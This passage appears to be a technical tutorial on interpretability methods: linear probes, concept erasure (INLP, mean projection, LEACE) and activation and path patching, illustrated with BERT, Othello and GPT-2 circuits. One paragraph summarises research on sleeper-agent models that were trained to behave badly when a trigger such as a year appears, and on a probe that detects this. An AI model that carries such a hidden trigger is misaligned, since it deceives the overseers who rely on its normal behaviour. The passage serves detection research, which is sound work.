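The natural states in the three-number example are (+1, +1, 0) for plural and (−1, −1, 0) for singular. A linear probe that outputs +1 and −1 needs weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1, and w₃ can be anything because h3 is always zero. So (1, 0, 0) is a perfect probe, and so are (0, 1, 0) and (3, −2, 7). Least-squares training that starts from zero weights ends at the solution with the smallest norm:

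w = (1/2, 1/2, 0)

This probe is correct on every sentence, but half of its weight is on h2, which has no effect on the reader, and none is on h3, which affects the reader most. Setting h2 to −1 in a plural sentence changes the probe's output from 1 to 0 but leaves y at +2.

None of the controls would reveal the problem, because h1 and h2 are identical on all natural inputs. A probe trained on h2 therefore has the same accuracy, selectivity and description length as one trained on h1.

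### Probe weights and the direction of the signal

In this example, the probe's weights point along (1, 1, 0), the direction in which the state changes between singular and plural. In most networks the weights point in a different direction, because a good probe also cancels out other things that vary in the state.

Suppose a state consists of two values, u1 = s + n and u2 = n, where s is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the sentence. Changing the grammatical number moves the state along (1, 0), but the best probe is (1, −1), because u1 − u2 is exactly s. Half of the probe's weight is on u2, which carries no information about grammatical number on its own. A probe can also leave out a value that changes with grammatical number. If u1 = s and u2 = s + n, changing the grammatical number changes both values, but the best probe is (1, 0),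 which gives u2 no weight.

For a least-squares probe with an intercept, the relation is exact. Let a be the signal direction, meaning the average change in the state per unit of s, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the states. Then

w = Var(s) Σ⁻¹ a,  and so  a = Σ w / Var(s)

A researcher who has only the probe can therefore recover the signal direction by multiplying its weights by Σ. The weights and the signal direction a are parallel only if a is an eigenvector of Σ, as it is when all other variation is equally strong in every direction. Neither has to match a component's read direction, which is (2, 0, 4) in the three-number example.

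The distinction matters when editing the state, because adding the probe's weights (1, −1) would raise u1 but also lower u2, which a real change from singular to plural does not affect.

Probe weights can also depend heavily on training settings. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports logistic-regression probes for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Their training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at four strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. The 30 features with the most weight in each regularised probe were compared with the top 30 in the unregularised one. The overlap (shared features divided by all the features on either list) was 0.62 with mild regularisation and 0.07 with the strongest. Probes that all fit the training data well can therefore rely on different sets of features.

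### Encoded but not needed

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether networks encode properties that their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network was trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer, and another was trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. They then probed both networks for tense, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

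With a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy on the past-tense version and 82.9% on the mixed one. Results for the number of the subject and of the object were similar. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison on the full training data, starting from random embeddings instead cut the accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. The two versions still had similar scores when both started from random embeddings, 63.1% and 63.8%.

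Their artificial task is cleaner because the irrelevant property is pure noise. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the experimenters inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. Probes could still detect the c with accuracy considerably above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details when they have spare capacity.

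These experiments show that a high probe score is not evidence that the task requires the probed property. The networks may still have made some use of tense, because nobody changed the tense information in a state and checked whether the answer changed.

Huang and Chang changed the states in their counting model. The count can be decoded from the final-layer object patches, but changing those patches does not affect the answer. The architecture partly explains this, because the model answers from the CLS token and nothing reads the patches after the last attention step.

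In the middle layers, copying the CLS token changed nothing. Huang and Chang, who checked 20 image pairs, offer the preliminary explanation that attention is still moving information from the object patches into the token, so later layers can undo the swap. That would also explain why object patches affect the answer before probes can recover the full count from them. Even copying a rectangle and two squares together from a four-object image into a one-object image never raised the answer to four.

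### Taking a truth probe apart

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's output. The researchers prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements incorrectly and tracked the logit difference between "True" and "False". Their main probe was a truth direction from earlier work, which they obtained by regressing the states on the truth labels. It is therefore a signal direction in the sense above, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

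They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer-20 state into 16,384 features. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's output is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to a very small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

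Next they removed groups of features from the state. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. The 27% comes from a set of 54 shared features. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was much smaller: 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. A third comparison used 16 features in each set:

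| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1%, so the model depends on this direction. Ranking features by alignment is a poor guide to which features the model depends on, because it ignores how active each feature is. The set in the first row, which takes activation into account, has nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction, yet it shares only 3 features with the 16 most aligned ones. The 16 most aligned features made up more of the state's length than the 16 shared ones (13.9% against 5.7%), so size doesn't explain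 the difference in effect.

In a run on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and the model did not become honest. The experiment covers one model and mainly one layer, so the percentages may not hold for other models or layers.

### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", with no boards or rules. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

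They then probed its states for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than their 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The natural conclusion was that the network encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. The same network plays both sides, so they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. Colour is harder because a linear probe can't multiply two numbers it reads from the state.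 If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and the turn is +1 for black and −1 for white, then a disc's colour is the product of the two. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also describes a linear board state, and reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of the network.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that a network has *learned* a model of the world only if an equally simple function of the input could not produce the same model. Information about which squares are empty does not meet this standard, because a square is occupied as soon as its name appears in the list of moves. The owner of a disc depends on every later capture, so a linear function of the move list would not be enough to determine it.

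To test whether the network uses the board, both teams changed one square in its internal state and checked the predicted moves against the rules for the altered board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the state by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe reported the new board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of a linear probe direction at each layer:

h′ = h + α p

If the altered board had N legal moves, the errors were the illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors without an edit to its internal state and 0.10 with one. The gradient method gave 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

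This is much stronger evidence than a flipped answer, because the edit has to produce a particular new set of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that such edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. But their success doesn't prove that the network reads every part of the probe's direction. In the three-number example, adding 4 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) to a singular state gives (+1, +1, 0) and a plural verb, although the half of the edit that changes h2 has no effect.

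The board does not fully explain how the network chooses moves, either. Late in the game, the network often settles on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than probes can recover the full board from. Edits to the board still worked in those positions, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits and that a simpler one may be enough when few squares are empty.

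### When an accurate probe is enough

Some uses of a probe require only that the information is in the state. For example, if a company shares a model's internal states with another firm, and a probe can recover a customer's medical condition from them, the states leak private information whether or not the model uses it.

A probe can serve as an alarm for bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year. The probe was the difference between the average states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although it was built without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it worked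 because the trigger changes the state so much that many directions would reveal it. Harmful behaviour that nobody planted might change the state much less, so the result doesn't show that such alarms work in general. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection but advise against using them to judge whether a model is safe.

A low score is limited evidence that a state lacks the information, because the probe may have been trained with the wrong labels. Linear probes on the Othello network failed only for this reason, which is a counterexample to Ravichander and colleagues' suggestion that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

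An accurate probe provides a candidate direction for explaining or steering a model, but researchers still need to test that direction with an experiment. Belinkov describes how Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's states, which improved the model's subject-verb agreement. Other researchers removed properties from the states and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing it harmed the model's predictions.

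## Erasing a piece of information and watching what changes

If a network uses a property, removing that property from a state should make the network's output worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a procedure with controls.

### The procedure

The researcher trains a linear probe for the property, takes its weight vector w, and subtracts the part of the state that lies along w:

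h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives the same output for every state, because w·h′ = 0. However, a new probe trained on the changed states can often still beat chance by using another direction, as *Null It Out* (2020) points out. The algorithm in that paper, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore repeats the two steps until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label:

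h′ = P_k … P₂ P₁ h,  with P_i = I − w_i w_iᵀ / ‖w_i‖²

A property with two values costs one direction per round, and a property with 41 values costs up to 41.

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on h′ and measures how much its performance drops. Almost any change to a state can do some harm, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions instead. If this does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property. The second supplies the correct label for the property as an extra input and retrains the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

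In the three-number example, the least-squares probe points along (1, 1, 0). Projecting out (1, 1, 0)/√2 takes both natural states to (0, 0, 0) and y to 0. Removing a random direction instead would reduce y for a plural subject from 2 to 4/3 on average. The test correctly shows that the reader uses grammatical number, but it can't show which copy the reader uses, because the projection removes both at once. Erasing h1 alone would also give y = 0, while erasing h2 alone would leave y unchanged. A probe could still recover the number from h2 after h1 was erased. No sentence produces the state (0, 0, 0), and a more complicated reader might respond to it in ways it never does on real text.

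### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts hidden words in a text. The base version has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. They erased six linguistic properties from its final states, which only the word-prediction layer uses. In the main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT got 94% right before any erasure.

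| Property (number of labels) | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency (41) | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech (45) | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type (19) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
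| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage caused by erasing the information had a magnitude of only about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions.

This doesn't establish that probe accuracy and damage are unrelated, because ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. If we instead measure damage as the extra loss beyond the random control, its rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58. Six properties are too few to put much weight on either figure. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance, since each erasure removed a different amount.

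They also hid the words from BERT and sorted the results by type of word. Erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect these errors from a model that had lost information about which kind of word belonged in the gap, so the erasure worked at least partly as intended.

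### How to remove less

INLP removes so many directions because it projects out the probe's weights rather than the signal direction. In the earlier two-value example, where u1 = s + n, u2 = n and s is grammatical number, it projects out (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Both values then become n + s/2, so a new probe can still partly recover s. The second round removes what remains of s, but also erases n.

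Mean projection uses the average states directly. For a property with two values, it projects out d, the average state for one value minus the average for the other:

h′ = h − (d·h / ‖d‖²) d

A linear probe can do better than a constant guess only if the average internal states for different values differ. For two values, it is therefore enough to project out the difference between their averages. With more values, the method removes one direction for each value, which is the average for that value minus the average for all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

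LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the averages equal, but it does so with the smallest possible change to the state. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its general formula. For a property with two values, it reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·a)] a

where μ is the average state, w is the least-squares probe, and a is the signal direction. The probe measures how much of the property the state contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along the direction in which the property changes the state. The formula needs no iterative training, and no other linear erasure (allowing a constant shift) has a smaller average squared change.

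The three methods leave different things behind in the two-value example. The last column assumes that s and n are independent and vary equally.

| Method | State after erasing s | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 |

If the next component reads n from u1, both INLP and mean projection will disrupt it, and a researcher could mistake this disruption for evidence that the component uses s. In the three-number example, all three methods give (0, 0, 0), so a better erasure method still can't distinguish h1 from h2.

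### The 2025 rerun

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
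|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

Erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the ones INLP found for dependency and fine part of speech, so two of the three original conclusions failed the procedure's own control. INLP needed 765 directions for fine part of speech this time, up from 585 in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the probes.

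Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, all of which passed the control. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the original figures implied. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 87, and erasing fine-grained part of speech now has the largest effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels and retrained, accuracy returned to about 97% with either newer method, but with INLP it returned to only 87% for dependency labels.

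The random control is easier to pass when an erasure removes few directions. Judging by the similarity between states before and after erasure, mean projection removes roughly 30% of a state's squared length for dependency labels, while erasing 41 random directions removes about 5%. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. The rerun also doesn't cover named entities or phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable.

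### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Erasing a property at one layer and position at a time can show where the network still depends on it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* does this for subject-verb agreement in BERT. In a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys [hidden verb] to the movies", it uses INLP to erase grammatical number from the state at either "boy" or the hidden verb.

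Erasing grammatical number at the noun made the model's verb agreement worse only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the verb did so only from about layer 9 on. The information must therefore have moved from the noun to the verb by about layer 9, and the researchers place the transfer between layers 3 and 8.

Probes could recover the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including those where erasing it no longer affected the verb. In those layers, the noun's state is like h2, at least for choosing the verb. Probes could also recover number at the hidden verb by the middle layers, though erasing it there did no harm until later layers. Attention was probably still bringing in the same information from elsewhere, much as in the counting model where swapping the CLS token's state had little effect until near the last layer.

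The researchers also trained one set of directions on nouns and another on verbs. Applying the verb directions to the noun, or the noun directions to the verb, had little effect. This is a good control because the same algorithm produced both sets for the same property. The result also shows that BERT stores number differently for nouns and verbs, even though one probe can recover it from both.

Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions. Accuracy fell by about 10 points at most when the verb couldn't attend to its subject, but by up to 40 when no token could. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words, and studying only the direct link would miss it.

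### When erasing a property changes nothing

A null result is harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where the researchers knew what the answer depended on. The network had to judge whether a sentence implied the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced. "I saw a poodle" implies "I saw a dog", but "I didn't see a poodle" doesn't imply "I didn't see a dog". The answer depends only on how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

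One of their networks, a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), got 79.8% of these right. They erased each property from the state just before the final classifier. Erasing either one changed the network's accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3. They then erased the correct answer itself. A probe's accuracy on the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the network's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In another network, the same erasure lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

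By the usual logic, the first network doesn't use information about the correct answer when it produces that answer. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the state is highly redundant and that the erasure removed too little. But redundancy can't be the whole explanation if the final classifier is linear, as they describe it, because a linear classifier can't recover an answer from a state where every linear probe fails. Either the probes missed directions that the classifier uses, or the classifier has nonlinear steps. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer.

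This weakens Elazar and colleagues' claim that BERT's predictions don't depend on phrase boundaries, since they too removed relatively few directions. Barez and colleagues add that a network may have another pathway that preserves the behaviour.

Rozanova and colleagues' alternative, which they call mnestic probing, keeps only the directions the probes found. If P is the matrix that projects those directions out, the new state is

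h′ = (I − P) h

In one experiment, researchers added the probed directions back one at a time and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy rose quickly when they added directions for the correct answer, the two properties combined, or the relation between the phrases. Directions for the context helped little more than random ones. Random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three sometimes matched the accuracy of the full state, so comparing against a single random set can mislead. Adding back any direction can also restore correlated information.

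Keeping only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-number example leaves the state and y unchanged. This shows that the direction carries enough information for the reader, but again it doesn't separate the two copies.

### What an erasure leaves behind or takes with it

Making the class averages equal guards only against linear probes. Suppose one entry of a state is always 0 for singular subjects, and +1 or −1 equally often for plural ones. Its average is zero for both, so mean projection and LEACE have nothing to remove. But two ReLU neurons can compute the entry's absolute value, which is always 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones.

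Later layers may rebuild a property from such traces. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from BERT with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy if the erasure was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points if it was at a higher layer. According to EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, a version of LEACE that uses each state's correct label can even increase the information available to nonlinear predictors, because the edit itself depends on the label.

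The opposite problem arises when two properties tend to occur together. He and colleagues study chest X-rays, in which patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Suppose a state reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average states with and without a collapsed lung, and let π₁ and π₀ be the proportions of patients with a collapsed lung among those with and without a tube. The average states of patients with and without a tube then differ by

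(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Linearly erasing the tube must make this zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, the erasure must make m₁ equal to m₀, which removes all linear information about the diagnosis. A researcher who saw diagnostic accuracy collapse might conclude that the classifier had relied on the tube, although the state held no separate information about the tube.

Real states do contain some separate information, and LEACE can leave it in place. He and colleagues could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE had removed the overall linear signal. They found similar leakage in four vision models across 85 pairs of facial attributes. Their alternative removes only the difference within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE and left about as much leakage. However, a researcher has to know which correlated property to hold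 fixed.

### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal edit is complete, meaning that it fully changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it changes nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.)

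Let δ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an erasure of a property with k values,

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] δ(probe's output, equal probabilities)

For an edit that replaces one value with another, completeness is simply the probability the validation probe gives to the new value. For any other property,

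selectivity = 1 − δ(output after, output before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible. The harmonic mean of the two is the edit's reliability. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but if it is also completely incomplete, its reliability is zero.

Canby and colleagues edited BERT's states at a hidden verb. The target was the subject's number, and the property to preserve was the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". These are the final-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting:

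| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the state to the other value. FGSM edits the state by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe. With both methods, stronger edits changed the targeted noun's number more completely but eventually disturbed the other noun's number. Gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. AlterRep had the largest effect on behaviour, cutting agreement accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings.

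*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. Its editing method, HDMI, reached perfect completeness and was generally more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods. But perfect completeness means only that a probe detects the new value, and selectivity is measured only on the properties chosen for testing.

INLP's score of 0.33 means that after the erasure, the validation probe still gave an average probability of about 83% to either singular or plural. Some information about number may have survived, but Canby and colleagues think it more likely that the probe gives confident answers on unfamiliar inputs. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on a state with number removed. The same is true of BERT's later layers. Changing "boy" to "boys", by contrast, gives a real sentence,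 so an edit that switches the number can be checked against the network's state on that sentence.

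## Swapping states between inputs to find which component reads them

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. The copied values come from a real sentence, whereas erasing a property can leave the network in a state that no real sentence produces.

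### Three runs and a score

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the altered prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
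2. Run the altered prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its saved value from the clean run.

They then calculate

score = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_clean − LD_altered)

where LD is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in all three runs. If LD is +3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the altered prompt and +0.7 after the replacement, the score is 4.2/7 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Barez and colleagues warn that scores can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, and that they become very large when the two prompts have nearly the same logit difference.

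In the three-number example, copying h1 from a plural sentence into a singular one gives the state (+1, −1, 0). This moves y from −2 to +2, a score of 1. Copying h2 instead gives (−1, +1, 0), and y stays at −2. Copying h3 also leaves y at −2, because h3 is 0 in both sentences and the swap doesn't activate the dormant pathway.

Unlike a probe, the swap distinguishes h1 from h2, because it makes them unequal. But no sentence produces the state (+1, −1, 0), so in a more complicated network the swap could activate a dormant pathway. The swap also requires knowing which part of the state to copy, which is harder when each property is a direction rather than a single number.

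### Restoring a state or inserting one

The three runs above restore a clean state in an altered run, which researchers call denoising. They can also do the reverse, called noising, and insert an altered state in a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting tests whether the clean state is necessary to maintain it. The results can differ when a later component depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

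| The later component needs | Restoring only A | Inserting only an altered A |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | changes nothing | breaks the behaviour |
| either A or B | restores the behaviour | changes nothing |

For example, a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Inserting an altered output for the head breaks the completion. In a run on altered text, restoring only the head's output does not repair the completion, because the word in place of "Peace" is still wrong. Restoring the neuron's output repairs it, because that output already reflects everything the neuron received in the clean run.

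Automated searches can have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores components one at a time and leaves each one restored if nothing changes. If the behaviour needs both A and B, this search discards whichever it restores first and finds only the other, whereas a search that inserts altered states finds both.

"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the altered run still supplies everything the two prompts share. Swapping states between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not components that only detect that the answer should be a country.

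### Direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2 and other models, treating neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin.

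Their measure y was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", these were 3.1% and 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised y to about 13.1. For a component z, they defined three effects:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

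The total effect in this example is about 93. Activation patching measures the indirect effect by inserting the state from the "man" sentence into the "nurse" sentence. A researcher can run the same sentence through a network under any combination of conditions, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Vig and colleagues also measured the indirect effect of attention weights in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. Changing the weights of 10 heads had as much effect as changing those of all 144. Many of the other 134 heads also mattered, but they reduced the effect and so partly cancelled others.

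An indirect effect includes every route from the component to the output. If patching an early head changes the answer, the researcher still doesn't know which later component reads that head's output.

### Path patching

Path patching lets only one chosen reader receive the altered state. The idea is easiest to see in a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream:

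G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give every route through the network its own copy of the input. Replacing x with another input x′ on only the route through both layers gives

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If f₁ does not respond to the directions that f₀ writes to, the output stays the same. Ordinary activation patching would replace both copies of f₀(x), so the output could change even if f₁ did not respond to f₀.

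Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the indirect-object task. To test whether a later head reads an earlier one through its query, they:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt, and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again with the earlier head's output replaced by its altered value and every other head's output frozen at its original value.
3. Save the query that the later head would compute in this run.
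4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query, and let everything after it run normally.

The change in the logit difference in step 4 measures how important the route is. The same steps work for a key, a value or the final logits. Ignoring normalisation and MLPs, the query changes by W_Q(u′ − u), where u is the earlier head's original output and u′ is its altered output. This expression combines the two conditions for reading, which are that the signal differs between the inputs and that the reader's weights respond to the direction of the difference.

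Wang and colleagues let the MLPs between the two heads run normally in step 2, so a positive result can mean that an MLP translated the signal before the later head received it. Comparing the two heads' weights can help check this, because a close fit, like the one between inhibition head 8.6 and the queries of mover head 9.9, involves no MLP.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. An early head might affect the output only through a later one, or it might affect the output directly while the later head strengthens or weakens the signal.

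Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In this account, an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends on a previous-token head. They replaced the input to all other routes into two induction heads with an unrelated text and compared the model's loss on each token with its original loss. Their score is 100% if the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% if the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

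The account scored 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries and about 53% for keys, but only 28.2% for all three together. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the combined score to 48.6%. So the induction heads read the expected signals, but they also read a lot of other information.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from GPT-2 small's answer. For the altered prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no repeated name.

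Wang and colleagues first patched the direct route from each head to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive effect on the right answer. At the end of the sentence, these mover heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, they multiplied early states at name tokens by each head's value and output matrices and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

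The researchers next investigated why the mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". They concentrated on the queries because "Mary" appears early in the sentence, so its keys probably contain little information about the task. They patched the route from every earlier head to the mover heads' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called the inhibition heads, had the largest effects. When all four were patched at once, the mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

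Repeating the search for the inhibition heads' inputs, and then for the inputs of the heads before them, gave the rest of the main circuit:

| Type of head | Heads | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | values of the inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | values of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | queries of the mover heads |
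| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | logits |
| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | logits |

The full circuit has 26 heads. Of the other 11, three have less distinct attention patterns and act through the inhibition heads' keys, and eight are backup heads that take over when the mover heads are deleted.

The inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated, or where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences. Swapping the two names in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. Replacing the names with random ones preserves only the position signal. The table shows the logit difference after each replacement. Without any replacement, it was 3.55.

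| Signal about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
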